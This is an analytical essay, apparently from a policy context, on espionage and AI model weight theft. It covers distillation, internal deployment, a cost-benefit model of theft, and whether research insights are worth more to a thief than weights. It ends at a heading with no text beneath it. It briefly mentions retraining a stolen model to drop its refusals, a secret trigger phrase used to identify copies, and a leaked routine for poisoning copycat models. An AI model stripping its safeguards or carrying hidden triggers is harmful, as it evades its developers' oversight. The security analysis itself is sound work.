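# Espionage and Model Weight Theft When Other Ways of Catching Up in AI Close

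## What a rival can take from an AI lab, lawfully or not

Model weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that a developer has paid to produce. It is one form of commercial and state espionage against AI developers, which also targets source code, experiment results and technical know-how. Most ways of profiting from a competitor's work involve no theft. Developers that trail the leaders read published papers, hire people who leave the leading companies, and train their own models on stronger models' answers. If the leaders publish less and keep their best models for their own research, trailing developers can learn less in these ways, and a trailing company or a government may consider theft more seriously.

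### Why a copied model works at once

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers to improve its predictions. The finished numbers are the model weights. RAND (2024), a nonprofit American research organisation, singled them out for protection partly because they combine the results of everything expensive about making a model: computing time, data and engineering tricks. Reported training costs at that time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

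Someone who copies the file skips all of that. According to RAND, they need only the model's architecture and enough computing power for inference, which means running the trained model. The architecture is the plan of how the numbers fit together. It is a small amount of information, and an expert might infer it from the file. In 2024, RAND put the cost of inference at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

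A copy also comes without the owner's controls. The company can close the account of a customer who misuses a model on its servers, but it cannot cut off someone who runs a private copy. That person can also retrain the model to drop its refusals. The owner cannot recall the file either. RAND counted at least one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The developers were Meta and the French company Mistral.

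The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold. The number of chips a rival needs to run the model depends on how it wants to use it. A modest cluster of AI chips can run a copy or two, but serving millions of customers or running thousands of copies to do research takes data centres.

### Product, researcher and research

A rival can already pay to use a product model, meaning one that a company sells or offers to the public. A rival who steals it therefore gains less than the training cost suggests. Unlike a customer, a thief avoids fees and monitoring and can inspect and alter the model's internals.

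An automated researcher is a model, with its supporting software, that does a substantial part of AI research and development itself. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its staff use AI, the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff work with agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps, writing and running code. By mid-August 2026 the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

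AI agents' research ability is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November showing that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and did well at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software. People still set the priorities, and OpenAI found that a human had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A thief who took such a system today would still need researchers good enough to steer it.

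The same model weights can serve as both a product and an in-house researcher. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a programming agent, to the public and also uses it internally. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's description of new data scientists giving Claude Code their entire codebase so that it can explain which data sources supply which dashboards. Outside customers can buy the same tool, but they never see that codebase. A product differs from an in-house researcher in whether the company has released the model, what software surrounds it (such as tools for launching experiments and reading the results), and which company data it can reach. The weights file contains neither the software nor the data, so a thief who copied even the best research model would also have to rebuild or steal both.

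Much of that workplace consists of internal research outputs: whatever a lab's researchers and agents produce and do not publish, such as experiment results, training recipes, code and logs. Even a log of failed experiments has a price, since it spares a rival the cost of repeating them. The most valuable part is probably what Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Their study, also from RAND, groups the insights by the stage at which developers use them:

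- Before and during training, they include the transformer (the network design underneath most current language models), discoveries about how performance grows with scale, and better ways of cleaning data.
- After the main training, they include reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer.
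- Once the model is in use, they include ways to run it more cheaply, for example by storing its numbers at lower precision, and ways to get better answers out of it, for example by having it reason in steps.

As such techniques accumulated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

An insight such as a training recipe can exist in code, in a design document and in the memories of the people who wrote it. Some insights are very small. Participants in the workshop behind the study thought that an idea like the transformer's could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Partly for this reason, RAND grades the protection of insights and the protection of weights on separate scales, although anyone who has a model's weights can work out some of the techniques used to make it. Stolen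 weights are ready to run, whereas a stolen insight is useful only once someone with chips, data and engineers builds it into a model. It can then improve every later model as well.

### The catch-up channels

A catch-up channel is any way a trailing developer gains from a leader's work. The legal positions below are broadly those of the United States, where most leading labs are.

| Channel | Example | Legal position |
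|---|---|---|
| Papers | Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and competitors built on it | Lawful |
| Hiring | Dario Amodei, an author of an early RLHF paper, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic | Lawful, provided that no confidential files or trade secrets come along |
| Open weights | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the weights of its R1 model online in 2025 for anyone to download | Lawful within the licence |
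| Distillation | A developer collects a stronger model's answers to a million questions and trains its own model on them | Lawful with permission; otherwise usually a breach of terms of use, and possibly a crime if the developer uses false accounts to get round a block |
| Theft | An intruder copies a weights file, or an employee copies training code for a new employer | Crime |

Hiring a rival's engineer can be lawful or involve theft, depending on what the engineer brings. Engineers who change jobs may take their general skill and experience with them, and no court will make them forget which ideas failed. In principle, the law also protects specific trade secrets carried out in memory, but it is much easier to prove that someone copied a file. Rivals can therefore learn a lot by hiring a lab's staff, and the lab cannot prevent this without becoming a worse place to work.

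People argue most about the word "theft" when it is applied to distillation. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that distillation originally meant using a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", often on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. The term now also covers sending questions to someone else's model and training on the replies, or using that model to grade one's own. Every AI company seems to do some of this. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had at least partly distilled OpenAI's models, and said that AI companies generally distil each other's. But the scale can go far beyond ordinary practice. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese labs had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

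Sokhansanj argues that even this is not model theft. The distiller never obtains the weights or the source code, and sees only the kind of output that any account holder can see, which makes it hard to call that output a trade secret. Breaking the terms of use is a breach of contract, but since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, it is generally not enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. The legal danger begins when a user who has been cut off returns under a false identity. Sokhansanj concedes that the best opposing argument is that networks of coordinated accounts may let a distiller learn more than any normal customer could, but thinks it would probably fail in court under present law. This reading of the law seems right, and it means that a trailing lab can take a good deal from a leader while risking little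 more than closed accounts.

Trade-secret theft, such as copying a lab's weights or secret code, can lead to criminal penalties under the US Economic Espionage Act, civil suits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. It is doubtful that these laws do much to deter a foreign intelligence service, since its officers are unlikely to stand trial in an American court.

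Whether or not distillation is lawful, it requires the model's answers, so nobody outside a lab can distil a model that the lab never lets outsiders use.

### Keeping the best model inside

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the standard definition of internal deployment: making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, points out that an internal model may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than a public one, such as being able to change the company's code and run commands on its infrastructure. An agent with those permissions works close to the other assets a thief would want.

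AI companies routinely make some internal use of models before releasing them. Part of the evidence comes from a closed-door workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society. In the resulting report, *When AI Builds AI*, Toner and colleagues write that the companies already use their own best models to build better ones, and that researchers often start working with a new model before the public can. One machine-learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would otherwise have taken hours. An employee of a leading lab described using internal tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are practice settings for training future models. These are anecdotes, and the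 report also cites a study in which AI tools sometimes slowed programmers down, but the OpenAI figures from a year later indicate much heavier use.

A lab might go further and not sell the model at all. If it sells access to a model that speeds up AI research by 50%, competitors can use it for their own research, and the lab keeps only whatever lead its chips, data and people provide. Competitors can also use the model's answers for distillation. Terms of use can forbid both, but the use of 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that a contract does little to keep out a determined buyer. Toner and colleagues list the gap between internal and released models among the signs to track, because a company that relies on research automation to stay competitive may keep its best model to itself for longer. Apollo Research expects long periods of purely internal use, possibly lasting a system's entire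 service life.

Sales pay for chips, and a lab that withholds its model while a competitor releases one nearly as good loses customers and gains very little. The CSET workshop documented a head start before release, not permanent withholding, which is a forecast.

Whether keeping a model in-house would be worth the lost revenue depends on how much AI can speed up AI research, and the participants disagreed widely about that. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities. The speed-up might compound, from perhaps 20% at first to tenfold and then a hundredfold, as each model helps to build a better one. It might fizzle because further gains require more effort or computing power than the automation supplies. The steps that AI cannot do might limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law in computer science. Or progress might keep requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. If the gains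 compound, a few months of exclusive use could open a gap that buyers of the lab's older models could not close, and Toner and colleagues warn that open-weight models might then stop following close behind the frontier. If the gains do not compound, the lab would give up a lot of revenue for a modest lead.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how far AI companies have automated their research. Toner and colleagues, writing for a Washington think tank, suggest that the United States and its allies consider using intelligence collection to find this out about foreign companies, especially those that take no part in voluntary disclosure. The aim of this spying would be to learn about their progress, not to copy their technology, but China or any other country could use the same reasoning to justify spying on American labs.

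Does closing the other channels increase the incentive to steal, or does a developer who is shut out spend more on its own research instead? Would a thief gain most from the weights of a model already on sale, the weights of an automated researcher, or the unpublished research that produced both?

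## The view that closing other channels makes theft more attractive

A trailing developer has little to gain from stealing from the leader if it can buy access to the leader's model, train on its answers and read how the leader built it. If those options close, theft becomes one of the few remaining ways to catch up. Economists call two goods substitutes when people buy more of one as the price of the other rises, as with butter and margarine. The claim that closed channels lead to theft treats theft and the lawful channels as substitutes in this sense, so it can be called "the substitution argument".

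### Stealing a model before its release

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) gives the clearest statement of this view. It opens with a model that OpenAI had in the summer of 2025 and did not plan to release for months, although it had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. A rival that stole such a model only after it went on sale would still be behind, because the company would by then have something better in-house. Delaney and Acharya argue that to take the lead, an adversary would have to steal internal models as soon as they are trained.

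They add that the automation of AI research gives thieves more reason to want an internal model and the company more reason not to sell it. Paying customers can then no longer buy the model, even as it becomes more valuable.

The argument works well for a developer that insists on being first, but many developers don't. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that Chinese developers aim instead to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that are good enough. A developer with that strategy can accept a model that is six months behind. Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, nevertheless gave a direct example of how withholding a model can motivate theft. When Lohn testified in April 2026, Anthropic had not let outsiders try its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. Lohn said that if China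 wanted to know what Mythos could do, it would have to steal it. The motive in that case is military curiosity more than catching up, but it also comes from a lack of access.

Aschenbrenner's *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter in the former OpenAI researcher's essay series *Situational Awareness*, had already made the substitution argument in 2024. He wrote that labs had published their research openly until a couple of years earlier, which was why a number of companies had fairly good models, but that the leading ones had since stopped. He estimated that better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, so two years of secret progress would give a lab the same advantage as a chip cluster ten times larger. He expected a few American labs to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked, and thought leaks were probably China's best chance of staying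 competitive.

The big gap has not appeared. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders in April 2026. Leaks may be part of the reason, as Aschenbrenner would presumably say. Distillation, which his chapter leaves out, explains at least part of why the gap is not larger, and it requires no break-in.

Covino and Delaney used this argument to appeal to the US government in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, shortly before the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, they called the theft of unreleased models the real risk to American interests. DeepSeek had already distilled the reasoning abilities of its large R1 model into smaller, cheaper ones. They reasoned that a Chinese company could do the same with a stolen American model, and would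 then need fewer of the chips that export controls keep out of China. One successful theft would therefore allow the distillation that the lab had prevented by withholding the model, and the lab could not stop it by closing an account.

Two other pieces argue for guarding internal models in particular. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Acharya and Delaney say that current security is probably too weak to keep states away from these models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) makes the newer argument that companies should protect internal models first, since the most capable and dangerous models are probably among them. The agreement among these four works is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because Delaney is an author of three of them and the fourth draws on Delaney and colleagues' *Risk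 Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) as the work of the same group. All four argue from incentives, and none gives a case in which a rival tried to steal a model because a lab had withheld it.

Writers in Washington use the same reasoning to describe what China is already doing. The House Select Committee on China presents theft as a substitute for buying in the title of *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, writes that China's weaknesses in AI outstrip its abilities and that it has therefore turned to illegitimate means. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum, in CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), describe three responses to American chip controls: getting computing power by other means (including smuggling), industrial espionage, and distillation without permission.

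That "therefore" needs more support. The House committee found Chinese buyers lawfully importing chips and chipmaking equipment while others smuggled chips and defrauded AI companies, which looks more like using every channel at once than moving from one to the next. Closing other channels may well increase espionage, but espionage plainly happens without such closures. Lohn traces Chinese hacking back more than twenty years, to the Titan Rain attacks on the US government and its contractors, long before anyone restricted AI chips.

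### When theft pays

It helps to write the choice down as a rule. In coldly commercial terms, a developer should steal if

p × V − C > 0

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds. V is how much more the developer gains from success than from its best lawful alternative. C is what the developer loses by trying, whether or not the attempt works. It includes expected retaliation, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the damage that would follow.

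V should count only the few months that theft saves, because a follower will get a model about as good in that time through the channels that are still open. Delaney and Acharya instead compare stealing a model with building one from scratch, which hardly any follower does. Building from scratch takes a training run costing nearly $1 billion and chips that China has trouble getting, so by that measure almost any leading model is worth stealing.

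In an invented example, each month of lag removed is worth $100 million to the follower, an attempt has a 40% chance of success, and C is $200 million. Theft then breaks even at a lag of 5 months, which is C divided by the product of p and the monthly value, or 200 ÷ (0.4 × 100).

| Lag the theft would remove | Expected gain, p × V | After subtracting C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $120 million | −$80 million |
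| 5 months | $200 million | 0 |
| 7 months | $280 million | +$80 million |
| 12 months | $480 million | +$280 million |

With these numbers, theft is worth attempting for a developer that is a year behind but not for one that is three months behind. The substitution argument is that closing other channels moves developers down the table by leaving them further behind.

Mahmood (2026) told the House committee in April, citing the research group Epoch AI, that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023. That is close to the example's break-even point, but only by coincidence. The usual measurements compare only released models. If the leader uses its next model internally for three months before selling it, a thief who takes it on the first day saves ten months instead of seven, and the expected profit in the example rises from $80 million to $200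 million.

American officials and their critics disagree about how much closing distillation would lengthen the lag. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), distillation is the core of the development strategy at six Chinese companies and has made their development much faster and cheaper. If the agencies are right, losing it would push those companies a long way down the table. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks that many in Washington exaggerate its role. Fedasiuk writes that the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning and that Moonshot worked out for itself how to run swarms of agents, so ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. V goes up on both accounts,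 but less on Fedasiuk's, because the follower's own research is a decent alternative.

One lab acting alone may hardly change V. If Anthropic withheld its best model while OpenAI and Google kept selling models nearly as good, followers would distil those, and stealing from Anthropic would gain them only the difference between its best model and the best on sale. Remler and Hayum also point out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil from that developer's model freely. The substitution argument is therefore strong only if most of the leaders withhold models at about the same time, and those models are much better than the ones still on sale.

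Withholding a model can also lower p, because a lab with no customers to serve can keep the model on fewer machines and give fewer people access to it. If that halved the chance of success in the example to 20%, the break-even lag would double to 10 months, and a follower 7 months behind would no longer find theft worthwhile. This advantage may not last, though. Aschenbrenner expected labs to run automated researchers on the huge clusters they had built to serve customers, and worried that they would guard those clusters less well than their training clusters.

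### Companies and states

For a company, most of C is likely to be retaliation. A company that steals may be sued, and its customers may not want to build on a product that a court could order off the market. If it sells abroad, it also risks American sanctions. Fedasiuk recounts that on July 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". Remler and Hayum propose imposing sanctions in stages. The US government would begin by sanctioning the middlemen who resell access to American models, and would forbid American cloud and AI companies to serve the Chinese developers. If the developers kept distilling, it would also cut them off from the American financial system.

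These threats are mostly about distillation, so they can make theft more attractive to a lab that already distills. Suppose that $120 million of the $200 million in the example is the expected cost of sanctions, and that the lab already faces the same sanctions for distilling. Theft then adds only $80 million, and the break-even lag drops from 5 months to 2. Penalties deter the worse offence only if they are heavier than those for the lesser one, which is a reason for caution about calling both theft. Fedasiuk would punish industrial-scale fraud but leave ordinary distillation alone, which would give followers a lawful way to keep up and something to lose if they steal.

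An intelligence service has no customers to lose and little to fear from a foreign court. Governments can retaliate with sanctions, expulsions or hacking of their own, but they have rarely done enough to stop one another from spying. Lohn recalls American optimism during the Obama years that China would agree to stop hacking for commercial gain, but hears much less of it now. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 to expect China to use a range of intelligence-gathering techniques against American AI companies (Defense One, 2026). *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage* (Whitney and Gaisford, 1999) models countries whose firms compete with each other, and finds that the spying country typically gains even when its target runs counter-espionage. In the model, when two producing countries spy on each other, both can gain because technology passes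 in both directions.

A state's V is also larger because it includes military uses that no company can sell. Aschenbrenner thought that once governments understood what advanced AI would mean, their intelligence agencies would do whatever it took to get into the labs. If that is literally true, the rule no longer depends on C, only on p.

China's behaviour doesn't fully fit this view, and Lohn calls its incentives to steal American AI "mixed". China blocks American AI services with its own firewall, and by late April 2026 it had bought none of the American chips that Washington had recently decided to let it buy. It also has reasons to distrust foreign models, which may carry their makers' political outlook or a hidden trigger. Source code that leaked from Anthropic in the spring of 2026 included a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product. A government that turns down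 chips it could lawfully buy, in order to build up its own industry, may not be willing to do whatever it takes to get American weights, though it might still want to study how they work.

Closing channels probably affects companies and states differently. A company for which theft is almost worthwhile may start stealing once its lag grows by a few months. For a state that already hacks foreign companies every week, theft became worthwhile long ago, but closing channels can move AI labs up its list of targets and lead it to spend more people, money and patience on them. This matters because *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies' defences at roughly the third of RAND's five levels, enough to hold off criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a well-resourced state. Such defences work partly because the best attackers are focused on other targets.

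A company can also benefit from a theft that its government carried out. The government then bears most of the cost and the company collects V, although the company still risks sanctions if anyone recognises what was stolen. The company's standing with its country's security services then matters more than its access to lawful channels.

### When the channels need each other

The main theoretical objection is that theft and the lawful channels may be complements, goods that people use together, as when people buy fewer cars because petrol has become more expensive. A thief may need published methods and experienced staff to use stolen files, so the files lose some of their value to the thief if the leaders stop publishing and nobody can hire their engineers.

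Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 would not do much for China "without the underlying recipe". Lohn gives the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. Someone who stole the designs would still find it hard to build one, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues from military history that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Scholars of international relations had tended to assume an "advantage of backwardness", in which latecomers close a gap cheaply by copying the leaders. The paper contrasts Imperial Germany, which built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, with China, which a century later was struggling to bring its jet fighters up to the American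 standard despite globalisation and the easier copying that came with the information age.

Statistical evidence points in the same direction. American University's *William Akoto, Who spies on whom?* (2024) reports Akoto's finding that state-sponsored cyber espionage between two countries becomes less likely as the gap in the complexity of what they produce widens. Countries far ahead have the most to teach, but Akoto's explanation is that states steal what they can use. The pattern could also arise because countries that make similar things compete for the same buyers, and so have more reason to spy on each other. In either case, China and the United States are close enough in AI to count as peers, so the finding gives no reason to expect less spying between them now. It does suggest that a follower that fell several years behind might steal less.

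This outweighs the substitution argument only if the stolen model's usefulness falls proportionally more than the lag grows. The rule can account for usefulness by including a usable share, u, which is the fraction of the stolen model's potential value that the thief can get out of it. V is then the monthly value times the lag times u. Suppose the leaders close their channels and a follower's lag grows from 7 months to 12, while u falls from 1 to 0.5 because the follower has lost touch with how the leaders work. With the other figures as before, V drops from $700 million to $600 million and the expected profit halves, from $80 million to $40 million, so the follower has less reason to steal even though it is further behind. If u had fallen only to 0.8, the expected profit would have risen to $184 million.

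For model weights, u probably does not fall very fast, because weights are ready to run, whereas a jet fighter's blueprints are useless without factories and metallurgists. The objection is stronger for training recipes and unfinished research, though it may be getting weaker there too. Lohn points out that as companies hand more work to AI agents, they write down know-how that used to exist only in people's heads, and a thief can copy it.

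The substitution argument also depends on which channel closes. It is strongest for distillation, because ending distillation lengthens a follower's lag but takes away little that the follower would need to run stolen weights. Ending publication and hiring also lengthens the lag, but it takes away the papers and people that could teach the follower to run them. By this reasoning, a lab that keeps its best model in-house while its researchers go on publishing and changing jobs would create about the strongest incentive to steal that it could, because a follower would lack the model but have everything needed to use it.

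### What each case predicts

If theft and lawful channels are substitutes, attempts should rise after a channel closes, and developers whose lag has grown most should make more of them. Thieves should prefer models that nobody can buy, and lose interest in a model's weights once the lab puts the model on sale. Companies for which theft is closest to breaking even should respond most. States that were already stealing should put in more effort, running longer and more expensive operations against the same few labs.

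If theft and open exchange are complements, they should rise and fall together. The most active thieves would be developers close behind the leader, with many staff who had trained or worked abroad, and they would try to take code, documents and people along with any weights. A developer that lost access to all of these would steal less and put its money into its own research. Cutting off contact would then protect the labs by reducing theft as well as open exchange, which is roughly the opposite of what Delaney and Acharya fear.

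Both predictions are probably partly right, because distillation and hiring affect a thief differently. Nobody can yet test either prediction on model weights, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft up to December 2025. That is weak evidence of restraint, because a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet. Thefts of older technologies offer a better test because court cases and archives eventually revealed them.

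## The view that research know-how is a better target than weights

Delaney and Acharya assume that a thief would want the model itself, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue in RAND's study of algorithmic insights that a rival might gain more by stealing the research that produced it. They accept that only the weights are ready to run. But they consider certain insights, in some respects, "more strategically valuable than any single model", because an insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards.

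The study does not estimate the value of any particular insight, so this argument rests on how the two assets work. Extending the invented example shows what the argument depends on. The follower was 7 months behind, and each month of lag removed was worth $100 million to it, so stealing the leader's weights would gain it $700 million once. Suppose it instead steals a training method that brings each of its new models forward by 2 months, and it finishes a new model every 6 months. It then gains $200 million per model until it would have learned the method anyway from a paper, a new employee or its own experiments.

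| Time until the follower would have learned the method anyway | Models that benefit | Value of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | $400 million |
| 2 years | 4 | $800 million |
| 3 years | 6 | $1.2 billion |

With these numbers, the method is worth more than the weights if the follower would otherwise have gone without it for more than 21 months. If the follower's engineers get only half the benefit from the method, the threshold rises to 42 months.

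Few secrets in AI seem to last for years. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner wrote that labs needed to protect their algorithmic secrets years before their weights, because they were already working out the methods for human-level AI. He thought these methods included new uses of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model trained this way that September, and DeepSeek published its own version, R1, in January 2025. Aschenbrenner was right that the method was important, but DeepSeek had a good version of it within about four months of seeing OpenAI's product.

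Even a short-lived insight can be valuable to a developer that has too few chips. If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, a developer with a year's worth of the leader's insights could match a result with about a third of the chips. It would also save the cost of finding out what works. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and test runs. Outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That hardware had other uses too, but part of the difference paid for experiments that a thief would not have to repeat.

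### Which insights repay a theft

RAND's three categories of insight would attract different thieves. Training-time insights have historically brought large and lasting gains. An example is the "Chinchilla" finding that, for a fixed amount of computing power, many developers should train smaller models on more data. The finding can be stated in one sentence, but only a developer that can afford large training runs benefits much from it.

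Post-training insights are useful to more groups because they cost little to apply. A small team can improve an open-weight model with a technique such as low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training insights and inference methods as possibly dangerous in the hands of small groups and individuals.

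Insights about inference can be useful sooner than other research insights. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it, which saves time. A company that stole such a method could apply it to its existing models within weeks, so stolen weights, which work at once, would be useful only slightly sooner. A Chinese company with many users and too few chips would have the most obvious use for such a method.

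Within each category, the study lists four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks and two that affect how much a thief would want it.

| Property | Range | Effect on a thief's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Size | From a trick that fits in a few sentences to a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code | One person can memorise a small insight, so an attempt is more likely to succeed |
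| Access | From a few researchers to much of the engineering staff | The more people need it for their work, the more people a thief can approach |
| Medium | Code, documents, slides, hardware or memory | The thief needs a hacker for some and a recruiter for others, which changes the cost |
| Observability | From obvious in the product to undetectable from outside | Rivals can copy what they can see, so there is less reason to steal it |
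| Transferability | From one type of model to nearly all | A portable insight improves more of the thief's models |
| Shelf life | From weeks to years | The thief's advantage ends when others find the insight or something better replaces it |

By these measures, the ideal target is a short trick that many employees know, that works on any model and that can't be inferred from the product. The idea of reasoning models was a poor target because anyone could see from the product that the approach worked, though the details of how to train one well were less visible.

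Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Know-how is somewhat easier to protect when there is more of it, and Gilli and Gilli's argument about jet fighters suggests that a large, complex system is also hard to reproduce. But the size of a training pipeline gives less protection against an intruder who can copy the whole code repository than against an employee who talks about it.

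It is also harder to prove the theft of an insight than the theft of weights. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* discusses a test in which a developer enters a secret trigger phrase into a suspect model to see whether it is a copy of the developer's own. No such test exists for a training method, and the accused company can say, often truthfully, that it discovered the method independently. The expected penalty is therefore smaller. Theft may also be more likely to succeed, since *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the security of algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than that of weights, even as labs publish fewer of those secrets.

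The known thefts fit this view. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including custom hardware designs and software for training advanced models. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights in the same period, at least through the end of 2025. But a single conviction is weak evidence of what thieves prefer, because engineers can only take what they can reach. A careful lab keeps its weights on servers, while its designs and documents pass through hundreds of laptops.

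### The case of human feedback

RAND's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider what a rival would have gained by obtaining the core techniques before researchers published them in 2017. The rival could have made any language model it was able to train far more useful and better behaved, though it would not have gained a ready-made model. Its advantage would have grown with each generation of models.

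The technique did turn out to be very valuable. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. But the example makes the theft look more useful than it would have been. The 2017 paper applied the method to video games and simulated robots, when no language model could hold a useful conversation. A spy who copied the draft in 2016 would have had to recognise its value for chatbots years before most of the field did, and everyone else could read the paper soon afterwards. A thief who takes unfinished research has to guess which of a lab's many ideas will matter, while one who takes a finished model can judge its value from benchmark scores.

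The study points out that using a stolen recipe also takes chips, data and engineers. Training with human feedback, for example, requires a large language model to start from, many human judgements, and engineers who can keep the reinforcement learning stable. A thief who lacks these might still sell the recipe to a better-equipped developer, or use part of it to fix one weakness in an existing system. Leading Chinese labs already have the data and the engineers, so they are mainly limited by chips.

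In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who worked on both studies, said RAND's earlier one started with weights because so much expensive work goes into them. The two positions are compatible, because weights suit an attacker that wants the leader's abilities now, while insights suit one that can train its own models and expects to keep doing so.

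### Skill that documents leave out

A lab's know-how also includes tacit knowledge, meaning skills that nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can. The idea comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Explicit knowledge, in a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, is what people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy in documents or computer files.

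Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented the bomb. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes two programs that had the plans but not the people who had made them. The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. The United States set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, which had all the written knowledge of the first one at Los Alamos. Its first two tests failed, and one did not knock down the tower that held the device.

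Neither case isolates the effect of missing skill. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in those four years, and Livermore's designers were trying new materials and designs, not copying old ones. Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably still succeed, but later, at greater cost and with more early failures. In AI, where the lead is a matter of months, a delay may make the stolen plans obsolete.

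Chinese steel plants provide a cleaner comparison. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to equip them with modern machinery and blueprints and to send experts to train their staff. The work ran late, and the aid stopped in 1960 when the two governments fell out. By then some plants had received both machinery and training, some only machinery, and some nothing. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed the three groups, which had been similar beforehand, over four decades. Plants with only machinery did better than those with nothing for about six years, but the advantage then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Plants that had also received training had about 20% higher output and productivity than those with only machinery within 20 years, and roughly 50% higher after 40 years. Only the trained plants developed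 new steelmaking processes and replaced the Soviet machines with modern ones.

This supports RAND's distinction between having a product and being able to make the next one. But the plants whose advantage faded had blueprints too, because these came with the machinery. The lasting gains came from teaching by experts who were expected to stay for three years on average. A thief who copies a lab's design documents is more like the plants that got blueprints but no teachers. A rival that wants tacit knowledge would do better to hire the people who have it, which is usually lawful. However, AI engineers in China know far more about their field than Chinese steelworkers knew about theirs in 1950, so they should need less teaching.

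### When agents write the research down

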